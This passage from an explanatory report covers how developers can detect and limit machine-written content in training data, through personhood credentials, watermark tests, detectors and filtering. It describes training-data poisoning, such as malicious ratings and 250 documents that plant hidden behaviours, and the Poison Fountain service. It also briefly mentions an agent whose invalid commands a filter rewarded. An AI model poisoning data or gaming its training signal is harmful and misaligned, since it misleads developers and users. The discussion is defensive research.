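The issuer computes 7⁷, which leaves 28, and returns 28 to the phone. The phone divides 28 by the blinding factor and gets 14, which is a valid signature on the original token, 5. The shop can confirm this because 14³ leaves 5.

The issuer has seen 7 and 28, while the shop sees 5 and 14. Even if they compare records, they can't link the two pairs, because a different token could have produced the same request. For example, a token of 10 with a blinding factor of 16 also gives 7. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the secret power as easily as in this example.

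The mathematics doesn't protect against every kind of tracking. If only one client requests a token at 3:02 and only one visits the shop at 3:03, the timing identifies Ana. An issuer could also track clients by using a different key for each, a risk that Rescorla and Barnes raise about their own design.

A token proves that a client passed a check before the visit. It doesn't prove that the holder is a distinct person, since someone with three phones can collect tokens on each. Like a CAPTCHA, it also can't show who used the browser afterwards.

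### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential digitally proves that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, base the idea on their claim that AI systems can't pass as people in the physical world or break modern cryptography. An issuer might therefore require an in-person visit or a passport, which people can usually get only by appearing before an official.

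The definition has two requirements. First, the issuer must give each person at most one credential and guard against theft and transfer, for example by setting an expiry date or regularly checking that the original holder still has the credential. Second, the credential must be unlinkable, meaning that neither the issuer nor the websites can use it to trace a person's activity across sites, even if they work together.

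A website nevertheless has to recognise a credential that someone has already used there. One way to do this is to compute a separate pseudonym for each site from a secret on the user's device:

pseudonym = hash(secret, name of the site).

The shop gets the same pseudonym every time Ana registers, so it can refuse her a second account. Her bank gets a different one and can't connect the two. Her device also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the secret belongs to a valid credential and that the pseudonym is correct, without revealing the secret.

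Proof-of-personhood credentials could help with ratings even when there is no machine-written text to detect. Hillel's team found that 100 malicious ratings could plant a false claim in a small model's multiple-choice answers. Without credentials, one person could send those ratings from 100 accounts. If a service counts at most five ratings on any subject per credential, the attacker needs 20 credentials. The limit has to apply to ratings as well as accounts, because otherwise one verified account could send all 100.

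The service can apply this limit before it removes user IDs from the training data. Unlike a detector, the limit doesn't depend on whether the ratings look suspicious. But 20 people who cooperate or sell their credentials can still plant the claim.

### World ID

World ID is the best-known attempt to issue such a credential worldwide. It comes from Tools for Humanity, a company that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, co-founded. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and converts the pattern into a code. The system compares this code with earlier users' codes to check that the person hasn't already enrolled. The person's phone then stores a credential, and zero-knowledge proofs let the person use it on different sites under different pseudonyms.

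By mid-2025, the project counted about 12 million verified people, or about 0.15% of the world's population. A chatbot company that accepted only World ID at that point would have excluded almost everyone.

Regulators have objected mainly to how the project collects biometric data. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting this data, after complaints that it gave people too little information, scanned minors and didn't let people withdraw consent. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner called the collection of iris and face images unnecessary and excessive. In January 2025, Brazil's regulator barred payments for scans because the money could influence people's consent. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data collected there.

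The company replies that the Orb deletes its images by default and that the system splits each iris code into encrypted parts held by different organisations. These measures reduce the damage from a leak, but the system still can't erase all of a person's iris data without letting them enrol again, because it needs some of that data to recognise them. In December 2024, a Bavarian authority ordered the project to provide a deletion procedure that complies with the GDPR.

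World ID depends on biometrics, but a personhood credential doesn't have to. Adler and colleagues suggest that a government could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number, without being able to trace how it is used. They take no position on which design is best.

### When a verified person lets an agent type

Suppose Ana has a personhood credential, logs in to the shop and lets her agent write and submit the complaint. The schemes would give the shop different evidence:

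| Scheme | What the shop learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth, with an agent that signs | Which operator's agent sent the request | Whether a customer asked for it, and who worded it |
| Web Bot Auth, with an agent that doesn't sign | Nothing | Whether the sender is a person or a machine |
| Privacy Pass | A client passed the issuer's check | Whether a person was still present |
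| Personhood credential, including World ID | A person obtained the credential behind the account | Whether she typed, wrote or read the complaint |

A shop that labelled the whole message "human" because of the credential would train on an agent's prose as an example of how customers write. More frequent checks wouldn't solve this, because Ana could confirm her identity before every message and still paste in text from ChatGPT.

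The credential could still support Ana's request if she explicitly delegated the task to her agent. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use personhood credentials to vouch for their AI assistants. In a fuller system, the agent would sign the request, and a separate statement would confirm that a credential holder had authorised this task. The shop could then record the agent as the sender and a real person as the source of the request. It would still need evidence of who wrote the text and whether Ana had read the final wording.

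Separate signatures and credentials don't establish that an agent is working for the credential's holder. If an account presents a credential on Monday and a signed agent uses the account on Tuesday, the agent may be working for the holder, for someone who bought the account or for a thief.

### Exclusion, control and rented credentials

Every proof of personhood excludes someone. Some people may lack a passport, a smartphone or a nearby enrolment office, and others may have good reasons to avoid any connection with the state. Adler and colleagues propose having several issuers that accept different kinds of proof, so that a person without a passport might use a biometric system or ask people who know them to vouch for them.

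That helps with access, but a developer should still label messages without a credential "unknown", as with unsigned photos. Otherwise the model would learn less from refugees, older people without smartphones and anyone wary of enrolling.

An issuer can also become too powerful. If most services require a credential from one organisation, that organisation can keep someone off much of the internet by refusing to issue or renew it. Competition between issuers reduces this power, but it also weakens the per-person limit, because a person can get one credential from each issuer. With three accepted issuers, seven people could supply the 20 credentials needed for the 100 ratings above. Adler and colleagues argue that limiting each person to a few credentials is still better than having a single issuer or no limit.

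People may not trust the promise of anonymity either. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that browser fingerprints can still link someone's visits across sites, and that a government could force services to hand over records. In a chatbot's logs, the messages themselves may identify the writer, as the experiment with Reddit comments showed. An unlinkable credential only ensures that the proof of personhood doesn't add another means of tracking.

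For training data, the most important objection is that people can sell, rent or lose control of their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" if services let people use one credential without limits. Workers would verify many accounts and hand them to AIs, much as people already solve CAPTCHAs for bots for a fraction of a cent each. Regular checks make this more expensive, but paid workers may tolerate them better than ordinary users do.

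Their main reply is that limits reduce the damage even when they can't prevent the sale. Someone who gives an AI their only verified dating profile can run one scam with it, but not a hundred at once. If the service bans that profile, the holder can't open another with the same credential. Limits work well for ratings, where an attacker needs many separate votes, but less well for text, because a single rented account can submit long documents all day unless the service also limits how much of one person's input it uses for training.

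## Estimating machine-written content in a whole batch or a trained model

Signatures, credentials and text detectors give evidence about one message or one sender. Developers may also want to know what share of a batch came from machines, or whether a trained model was trained on machine-written text. They can often find out even when they can't tell whether a machine wrote a particular message.

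### Correcting the flagged share

Suppose a text detector flags 12% of the messages in a batch. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is 70% and its false-positive rate (FPR) is 1%. If machines wrote a share *a* of the messages, the flagged share *r* is

*r* = *a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR.

Solving for *a* gives

*a* = (*r* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

which here is 0.11/0.69, or about 16%. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

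In a batch of 10,000 messages, this detector misses about 480 machine-written ones and wrongly flags about 84 human ones. The formula corrects the total for both errors, but it doesn't identify which messages were misclassified.

Even a very poor detector can give a good estimate of the machine-written share of a batch. For example, if machines wrote 16% of a million messages, a detector with a true-positive rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 20% would flag 21.6% of them. Nearly four in five of those flags would be wrong, but random sampling error would shift the estimated share by less than one percentage point in most batches of that size.

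A larger batch doesn't help if the error rates are wrong. If the poor detector's false-positive rate is really 21%, the same flagged share means that machines wrote 7% of the messages, not 16%. For a better detector, the true-positive rate is usually the bigger problem. Pangram caught between 20% and 94% of rewritten abstracts, depending on which model had rewritten them. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a flagged share of 12%, the actual machine-written share could be anywhere from 12% to 58%.

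A developer therefore has to measure both rates on its own data and repeat the measurement whenever a new model appears. Pasted replies that match a provider's output records are a convenient sample for measuring the true-positive rate, but they cover only that provider's models.

### Estimating the share from word frequencies

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimate the share without classifying any single text. They treat the batch as a mixture,

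(1 − α)*P* + α*Q*,

where *P* is the probability distribution of human texts, *Q* is that of machine texts and α is the machine share. They then choose the α that makes the observed texts *x*₁, *x*₂, … most probable, which is the value that maximises

Σ log((1 − α)*P*(*xᵢ*) + α*Q*(*xᵢ*)).

When only one word is used, this gives the same answer as the correction formula. Suppose "commendable" appears in 1% of human sentences, 10% of machine sentences and 2.8% of the sentences in the batch. The best estimate of α is (2.8 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 20%. A sentence with the word then has a 71% chance of coming from a machine, and a sentence without it has a 19% chance. Neither probability is decisive enough to classify a single sentence, but the batch as a whole can be used to estimate the machine-written share.

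Liang and colleagues used all non-technical adjectives at once. For each adjective *t*, they measured *p*(*t*), the share of human sentences containing it. They then calculated *P* for each sentence by multiplying together *p*(*t*) for every adjective it contained and 1 − *p*(*t*) for every adjective it lacked. They calculated *Q* the same way, using shares from machine text. The human text came from peer reviews written for AI conferences before ChatGPT, and the machine text came from reviews that a language model wrote after being given the papers.

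They tested the method on mixtures of reviews with known machine-written shares from 0% to 25%. Its estimates were off by less than 1.8 percentage points on later reviews for the same conference and less than 2.4 points on reviews for other conferences. The best competing detector's estimates were off by up to 6.2 and 11.2 points, respectively.

After ChatGPT's release, the estimated share of machine-written sentences in reviews for ICLR, a large AI conference, rose from 1.6% to 10.6%. Reviews for a group of *Nature* journals showed no significant rise. Light proofreading by ChatGPT barely changed the estimate, but reviews that a model had expanded from a person's outline counted almost fully as machine text. By this measure, the teacher's letter about the school trip would count as machine-written, even though she supplied the facts.

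The method can also be used to compare groups. Reviews submitted in the three days before a deadline had a higher estimated share of machine-written text than earlier ones. A shop could compare messages from its app with messages from its website to find out where machine-written text comes in.

*Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) still uses this estimator, but the word frequencies it relies on go out of date. A list that relies on "delve" could miss text from newer GPT models, and the estimate would be too high if people have started using "meticulous" themselves. A developer needs recent samples of both human and machine writing, but recent text that certainly came from people is hard to find.

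### What two studies of the web found

The largest current estimates concern web pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, analysed 490,000 English-language pages. The sample had 10,000 pages from each of 49 snapshots in Common Crawl, a public web archive, between January 2021 and July 2026. The study used Open Pangram, a public version of EditLens, as its detector.

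It flagged 10% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot as written or substantially edited by AI. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, it flagged 35%. However, only 10% to 15% of pages had a publication date, and those pages weren't a random sample.

Open Pangram also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which Pew Research Center interprets as a sign of false positives. The published shares don't correct for these or for AI-written pages that the detector missed. Pew gives no true-positive rate, but if it were 70% and the false-positive rate were 1%, the corrected share would be 13% instead of 10%.

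In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) corrected for false positives and missed AI text in a sample of 5.1 million pages. They ran Open Pangram on every page and used Binoculars as a second detector for English. They estimated the false positive rate from old pages and the true positive rate from labelled test sets, and let both rates vary with language and other features of the page. They estimated that 24% of all pages in August 2026 contained AI-written or AI-edited text. Among English-only pages, the estimate was 32.8%.

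The English figure is more than three times Pew's. For missed pages alone to explain the gap, Open Pangram would have to miss about 72% of AI-written pages. The studies also prepared their samples differently. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, one of the steps that together removed 42% of all captures. Their 95% interval for English pages, 32.2% to 33.4%, accounts for uncertainty about the detectors but not about which pages to count.

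A trend in the machine-written share can be more reliable than the estimate for any one period, because a constant error affects every period in a similar way. But the error can change over time. Visokay and colleagues point out that web pages have become longer and that detectors work better on longer text, so the flagged share can rise even if the machine-written share doesn't.

The same could happen in a chat service. Suppose machines always write 20% of messages, and a detector catches 90% of their long messages and 30% of their short ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If long messages grow from 30% to 60% of all messages, the flagged share rises from 10.4% to 14%. An operator can avoid this false alarm by estimating the machine share separately for long and short messages.

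These percentages can't be used as the base rate for a training stream. Common Crawl collects public pages, and Pew warns that it probably underrepresents sites that require a login, where most chat takes place. Chat messages are also much shorter than web pages. An operator can copy the method, including the use of old text to measure false positives, but has to estimate the rate in its own data.

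### Scoring a batch before an update

An operator deciding whether to go ahead with a training run may only need a warning that a batch looks unusual. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026), a September preprint by independent researchers, proposes a score for this. The score combines three statistics: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly the frequencies of words and phrases fall from common to rare, and how much the text's measured predictability varies between three small language models. Machine text should have a narrower vocabulary, fewer rare phrases and less variation between the models.

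The score measures how far the batch is from clean text:

*s* = √((*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ)).

Here *f* contains the batch's three statistics, μ contains their averages in clean text, and Σ describes how they vary together. If they varied independently and were 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations from those averages, the score would be √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. Σ prevents the score from counting the same change twice when two statistics usually move together.

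The tests were tiny. In the first, Myakala and colleagues built 36 collections of 20 documents from a few clean sentences and repetitive templates. The score's rank correlation with the synthetic share was 0.930, but vocabulary alone reached 0.969. In the second, they used the score to separate 12 clean documents from 12 generated by a small language model. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.82 and 0.96 for models from families kept out of the scoring panel.

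False positive rates on six kinds of clean text, five of them made from templates, were between 4.4% and 6.7%, against a target of 5%. A simpler way of setting the threshold had produced rates as high as 21%.

These results don't show that the score works on fluent chat text. Myakala and colleagues haven't compared it with existing detectors or tested text from models trained repeatedly on their own output. They tried removing the highest-scoring text, but couldn't show a benefit because the synthetic text hadn't harmed the model. When they removed 75% of the text, they also deleted real facts, and the model recalled fewer of them.

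An operator could use such a score to hold back an update until someone has reviewed the batch. A high score wouldn't prove that machines wrote the batch, since thousands of customers complaining about the same recalled kettle would also use a narrow vocabulary. With a false alarm rate of 5%, an online learner that updates every five hours would pause needlessly once or twice a week, and its data would go stale each time.

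### Traces of watermarked text in a trained model

Sometimes only the model is available, because a supplier trained it or the operator deleted the logs. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed how to test a model for radioactivity, the trace left by watermarked training text.

If a green-list watermark uses the two preceding tokens, the green list after "boiler has" is the same in every marked reply. Suppose "been" is green and "stopped" is red. Marked replies then continue with "been" more often than they otherwise would, and a student model trained on them learns to do the same. It doesn't learn the key, so it doesn't pick up this bias after word pairs it never saw in marked text.

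Running the ordinary watermark detector on the student's output is a weak test because most word pairs carry no trace of the watermark. A tester who has the student's weights can instead feed it marked text and check whether the next token it predicts at each position is green. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a student without the trace should predict green tokens about 25% of the time. Over 225,000 tokens, a rate of 25.4% gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁵, so chance alone would produce a rate at least that high in only about one in 100,000 tests.

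As in ordinary watermark detection, each combination of context and predicted token counts only once. Sander and colleagues also skip any context that has already appeared in the text the student is reading. That text is watermarked, so the student could copy a green word from it without having trained on marked text. When the tester could only read the student's answers, models that had never trained on marked text had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ without this rule, which would have looked like very strong evidence that they had. With the rule, the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

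In the main experiment, a Llama 2 chat model wrote 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, about 14 million tokens in total. The student, an older Llama model, trained on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. With only 5% of the training data marked, a test on the student's weights gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵, even though the tester used different marked text from the same teacher. A tester who could only read the student's answers needed about 10%. When the tester had the exact marked text from the training data, 1% was enough with or without access to the weights.

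The trace was weaker when the watermark used more preceding tokens, because each context then occurred less often in the training data. Further training on human text also weakened the trace but didn't remove it. In one test, the p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, found the same effect with watermarks that preserve the model's average word probabilities. They used distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. A student with 3 billion parameters trained on about 2,000 maths solutions written by a model with 14 billion. All three watermarks tested, Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text and TextSeal, left a clear trace in the student. For TextSeal, the p-value was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰.

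That extreme figure comes from very favourable conditions. All of the student's distillation data carried the watermark, and the researchers tested the student with the same solutions it had trained on. The result shows that a watermark can survive distillation, but it doesn't establish the smallest share of watermarked text the test could detect in a mixed stream of chat messages.

### Tracing the source of a positive result

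An operator that still has the batch and the key can test the text directly. Testing the model is useful for checking the filters. A provider that believes it has removed its own model's output from the training data can test the new version with its key before release, and stop the update if it finds a trace.

An operator that saves every version can also look for the update that introduced the text. If Monday's version shows no trace and Tuesday's does, Tuesday's batch is the first place to look, although a trace that had built up over weeks could also cross the threshold that day. A positive result for the current version alone is less helpful, because an online learner may have picked up the trace months earlier. A provider that used a different key for each product could also tell which product's text had come back.

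A negative result applies only to the key the operator tested, and the test can still miss a small amount of marked text. If Anthropic tested a new Claude model for Claude's watermark and found nothing, a tenth of the training messages could still have come from ChatGPT, or from a promotional bot running Qwen3 without a watermark.

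## From signals to a training decision

No single test covers every source of machine-written text, so a developer has to combine several and then decide what to do with each message. A message that a model probably wrote may still contain a customer's request, so its likely origin alone isn't enough reason to delete it.

### Adding up the evidence

The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If machines write 15% of messages, the odds that a given message is machine-written are 15 to 85, or about 0.18. Bayes' rule updates these odds with each test result:

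odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

Each LR is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result for a machine-written message divided by its probability for a human one. If a classifier flags 70% of machine-written messages and 1% of human ones, a flag has a ratio of 70. It raises the probability that the message is machine-written from 15% to 93%, or odds of about 12.4. The absence of a flag has a ratio of 30/99, or about 0.3, and lowers the probability from 15% to 5%.

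The same flag is weaker evidence where machine-written text is rare. If machines write only 2% of the messages that arrive through a shop's phone app, a flagged message has a 59% probability of being machine-written. The developer therefore needs a separate starting figure for each channel and has to keep it up to date. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of web pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then. The share in chat may change at a different pace.

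Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent both among machine-written messages and among human ones. Two text classifiers rarely meet this condition. If each has a ratio of 70, their product is 4,900, and two flags seem to make machine authorship 99.9% certain. But if both react to the same plain sentences and always flag the same messages, the second flag adds no information and the probability is still 93%. It is safer to treat the pair as one signal. To get its ratio, the developer takes messages of known origin and divides the rate at which both flags appear on machine-written messages by the rate at which both appear on human ones.

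The signals also have to concern the same role. For Ana's complaint about her kettle, the shop should calculate separate odds for the sender, using evidence such as pointer movements, and for the author, using evidence such as a watermark.

### A filter for a million messages

Suppose a provider collects 1,000,000 messages, and machines wrote 15% of them. Of those 150,000, 60% carry a watermark that the provider can test. The test catches 80% of the marked messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked ones. The provider drops everything the test flags, runs the classifier with rates of 70% and 1% on the rest, and drops what that flags too. (All these figures are invented.)

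| Stage | Machine-written messages left | Human messages left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 150,000 | 850,000 |
| After the watermark test | 77,940 | 849,150 |
| After the classifier | about 23,400 | about 840,700 |

Machine-written messages still make up 2.7% of what the provider keeps, and the provider has lost about 9,300 human-written ones. Around 18,000 of the remaining machine-written messages never had a watermark, so even a perfect watermark test would only reduce their share to 2.1%.

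If most messages are short, both true-positive rates might be half as high. About 74,000 machine-written messages would then remain, making up 8.1% of the data, and the provider would lose as many human messages as before.

Dependence between the tests also affects the machine-written share. The table assumes the classifier catches 70% of the marked messages that the watermark test missed. If the watermark test missed them because they were short, the classifier might catch only 30% of them, and the share would be 3.5%.

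The right threshold for dropping a message depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If losing a human message does twice as much harm as training on a machine-written one, the provider should drop a message only when the odds that a machine wrote it exceed 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If human messages in Welsh are so scarce that losing one does ten times as much harm as training on a machine-written one, the threshold for Welsh should be 91%.

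### Dropping, reviewing and down-weighting

Dropping isn't the only option. Take the job applicant who typed "make this less stiff" above a cover letter by ChatGPT:

| Action | Effect on the applicant's message |
|---|---|
| Drop | The model learns nothing from it, not even from his request |
| Down-weight | The request and the letter both count for less |
| Hold for review | A reviewer or later evidence decides |
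| Tag the source | The model trains on everything, with a label on the letter |
| Exclude from the loss | The model reads the letter but doesn't learn to write it |

Dropping whole records is simple and saves computing time. *Flatter Tokens are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* (2026) explains that ignoring individual tokens instead saves almost none, because the model still has to process the whole text. But dropping records can waste a lot of data. In *Surprise Masking* (2026), a study of private data, removing every record with a suspicious token left only 293 of about 11,250. Because the number of training steps was fixed, the model went through the remaining records about 77 times instead of twice.

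Reviewers can restore some human messages that the classifier flags, but they also make mistakes. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 people were 87.6% accurate on average at telling human from machine text across nine languages. In the example above, the classifier flags about 63,000 messages, of which 8,500 are human. If reviewers were that accurate on both kinds of text, they would restore about 7,400 human messages and wrongly release about 6,800 machine-written ones. Reviewing every flagged message at a minute each would take more than 1,000 hours and expose private chats to more readers. Reviewing a small sample, or only the groups the filter affects most, makes more sense.

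Down-weighting keeps the doubtful messages but reduces their influence. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* studies a series of models, each trained on new human data and the previous model's output. The older human data is no longer available, perhaps because privacy law required the company to delete it.

Estimating an average shows how the weights work. Let *w* be the total weight of the human data, and let *k* be the number of generated items per human item. We measure squared error in units of the error from the current human data alone. The new estimate's error then has three parts: *w*² from sampling the human data, (1 − *w*)²/*k* from sampling the generated data, and (1 − *w*)² times the previous model's error. In the long run the error *V* stops changing, so

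*V* = (*w*² + (1 − *w*)²/*k*) / (1 − (1 − *w*)²).

When the amounts of human and generated data are equal, unweighted mixing gives the human data a weight of 0.5, and the error is 0.67. The best weight is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, which lowers the error to 0.618. With nine generated items per human one, unweighted mixing gives the human data a weight of 0.1, and the error is 0.53. Raising the weight to 0.28 cuts the error to 0.28. The paper proves that unweighted mixing is never optimal in the models it covers.

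Generated data helps here because it carries information from human data that the company no longer has. The result doesn't justify giving any weight to a promotional bot's messages, which carry no such information.

### Resampling by detector score

To use these weights, a developer must know which items are synthetic. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, used a detector's score instead. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million) on Wikipedia articles. Each model received the first 256 tokens of a passage and wrote the next 256. The researchers added these continuations to the human text in the next generation's training pool and repeated the process for nine generations.

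Their detector was a small classifier called ModernBERT. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.986 on familiar kinds of text and 0.943 on new subjects with text from a new model. If *q* is the detector's probability that a machine wrote a passage, the passage gets a weight proportional to

(1 − *q*)ᵇ.

The exponent *b* corrects for the detector's tendency to call text machine-written. For the researchers' detector, *b* is about 7.5, so a passage with a *q* of 0.1 is more than 80 times as likely to be drawn as one with a *q* of 0.5. The researchers drew one and a half times as many passages as the pool contained, using no passage more than ten times.

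In one setting, with output from several generations in the pool, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29.3 to 31.8 without the detector and to only 29.7 with it. Across all settings, resampling lowered the final perplexity by between 1.5% and 25.7%.

When the pool was half human and half synthetic, training on the resampled data even beat training on the human half alone, which is all that a perfect detector would keep. Drayson and colleagues conclude that well-chosen synthetic text can be valuable. But the resampled data had three times as many passages as the human half, so the models trained on it may also have benefited from more training.

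The experiment supports weighting text by its detector score instead of giving it a yes-or-no label. It doesn't show how well this would work on chat messages, which are far shorter than 512 tokens, or against someone trying to evade the detector. All the synthetic text came from earlier versions of the learner.

### Tagging the source

A developer can also train on everything and label each item with its origin. Translation researchers have long done this with training data they create by having a model translate real sentences back into the source language. They put a special token before each machine-made sentence. *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019) reports that tags improved English–German translation by 1.88 points on BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) suggests that separate tags for different kinds of synthetic data can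 help further.

In those cases, the machine-made sentences were the input. *Enhanced back-translation for low resource neural machine translation using self-training* (2020) instead tagged machine-made sentences that the model had to learn to produce, and found no significant gain over leaving them untagged. A chatbot that learns to write from machine-written text is closer to this second case.

Work on web pages suggests that the labels should be specific. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with each page's web address performed as well after 60 billion tokens as a model trained without the addresses did after 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference, although *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that more detailed versions of those labels helped. A tag that names the model and the product may therefore be more useful than one that just reads "AI".

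Tags can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages, that models trained with such tags became worse at inferring the source from a short context. Many chat prompts are short. In the worked example, the 23,400 machine-written messages that both tests missed would also carry the tag for human writing.

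### Keeping text as context

Loss exclusion lets the model read a passage without learning to produce it. Training normally adds up −log *p* for every token, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to that token. With loss exclusion, the total is

−Σ *mᵢ* log *p*(*xᵢ* | earlier tokens),

where *mᵢ* is 0 for tokens in the excluded passage and 1 for all others. The excluded tokens still appear among the "earlier tokens", so they help the model predict what comes next.

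The developers of many chatbots already treat the user's whole message this way in training. According to *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026), developers often give input tokens a placeholder label such as −100, so that only the reply counts towards the loss. The model then can't learn the style of a pasted letter directly from the letter. The risk remains when training includes the users' own text, or when the target is the code in a user's file, as in *Echo*.

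In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested loss exclusion with toxic text. They continued training a one-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from toxic Reddit documents. When they excluded the toxic sentences from the loss, the model recognised toxic comments better than one trained normally on the same text, and produced much less toxic text.

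They also tried penalising the model for giving those sentences a high probability. This version was more sensitive to false positives, and its perplexity on harmless Reddit text was 17.9, compared with 17.1 for exclusion. If a filter wrongly flags a customer's message, a penalty teaches the model to avoid writing like that customer, whereas exclusion only removes the message from training.

Working on passages instead of whole documents also saves good data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping their knowledge of biology. Filtering individual tokens removed as much medical knowledge as filtering whole documents, with less damage to biology. They also tried replacing the unwanted tokens with a blank marker, which is stricter but could make a reply in a chat impossible to follow, because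 the letter under discussion would be missing.

Loss exclusion is usually the best choice for mixed messages if the developer knows where the machine-written part begins and ends. It should also block most of the hidden transfer of traits that happens when a model learns to reproduce another model's text, though this is a guess. It can't help with a bot's thumbs-up, which contains no words to exclude.

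### Limiting what undetected input can do

Some machine-made input will always get through, so the developer also has to limit its effect. Its percentage of the data can be a misleading guide to that effect. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those experiments concerned initial training, but Hillel's team found a similar pattern with ratings.

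A cap on how many items each account can contribute limits how many machine-generated items reach the training data. Suppose one operator's ten accounts sent 20,000 of the messages that the filter missed. A cap of 20 per account reduces them to 200. But if the operator opens 100 accounts, 2,000 get through, so the cap works best where new accounts are expensive or require proof of personhood. A second cap on near-identical messages, whichever accounts sent them, would make it harder to get around the first by opening more accounts. Caps also reduce the influence of people who use the product all day.

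Delaying updates gives other evidence time to arrive. For example, an issuer may revoke a certificate, or a security team may ban a network of accounts. Suppose the company catches half of the remaining bot accounts every two days. Then 93% of them are still active after five hours, the length of Cursor's training cycle, and 9% are still active after a week. The drawback is that the model learns from older data, so an online learner might apply fast updates only to low-risk signals, such as when to show a suggestion, and delay anything that could teach it facts or opinions.

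The developer can keep a fixed set of verified human data and mix some of it into every training run, so that the model can relearn rare words it has lost. The developer can use another part of the set to test whether the model still handles rare expressions.

The set has to come from people who agreed to its use, ideally with a record of how they wrote the text. New text has to be added as language and products change.

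Finally, the learner must not be able to change the filter. If the same weights generate replies and classify incoming text, each update also changes how the next batch is filtered. A separate, frozen filter avoids this, but it becomes outdated as new models appear. People should update it on a schedule and test it on labelled data collected outside the training loop. Even a frozen filter can create bad incentives, as it did with the invalid commands from Cursor's agent.

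### What the filter costs

An average false-positive rate can hide large losses for one group. Suppose 5% of the human messages come from people writing in a second language, and the classifier wrongly flags 8% of theirs but only 0.63% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still 1%, but this group accounts for 40% of the losses. Detectors differ in whether they have such a bias and against whom. Setting a separate threshold for the group would reduce its losses but let more machine-written text through.

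A filter also favours text that looks human to the detector, so it is more likely to remove a carefully edited complaint than one with typing mistakes and slang. In Drayson and colleagues' experiment, models trained without the filter produced text that became easier to detect with each generation. But a model trained on text that passes a detector will probably produce text that passes it more often, which may eventually make the detector less effective.

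The filter's largest loss may be genuine requests that agents send for customers like Ana, which don't count as false positives because they are machine-written. If 40,000 of the 150,000 machine-written messages in the worked example were such requests, a filter that drops 84% of all machine-written messages would discard about 34,000 of them, more than three times the number of human messages it loses. A shop that learns only from the remaining messages would know less and less about customers who use agents.

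### Should quality replace origin?

Some researchers would avoid these losses by judging items by their quality instead of by who wrote them. Some evidence supports this approach. Kang and colleagues found that rephrased web text sped up training, and *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports better performance from mixing equal amounts of rewritten and original web text. Yi and colleagues found that filtering with a verifier also helped, until the verifier's bias outweighed the benefit.

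In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) go further and argue that with enough computing power "the best data filter is no data filter". They trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. In models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually outperformed all five filtered versions. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order.

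But those pages date from before 2023, when the web contained little AI text, and nobody had designed them to mislead a model over repeated updates. Mohri and colleagues make an exception for false content that looks like high-quality writing.

Zhang and colleagues studied that kind of content from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to AI companies' web crawlers. In a sample of its code, 66.5% of the files contained errors such as broken logic or misused functions. Yet 93.6% of its code passed a public filter for training data, close to the 95.0% pass rate for real code from GitHub. A filter that scores educational value rated the service's text slightly above ordinary web text. Six language models used to identify the errors agreed poorly with human experts.

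These filters failed because they measure form. In a common type, described in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), developers train a classifier to distinguish a small set of good documents from a large set of ordinary ones, then keep whatever resembles the good set. If the good set consists of polished prose, "shorter pls" will score badly, although it is useful evidence of what a user wants.

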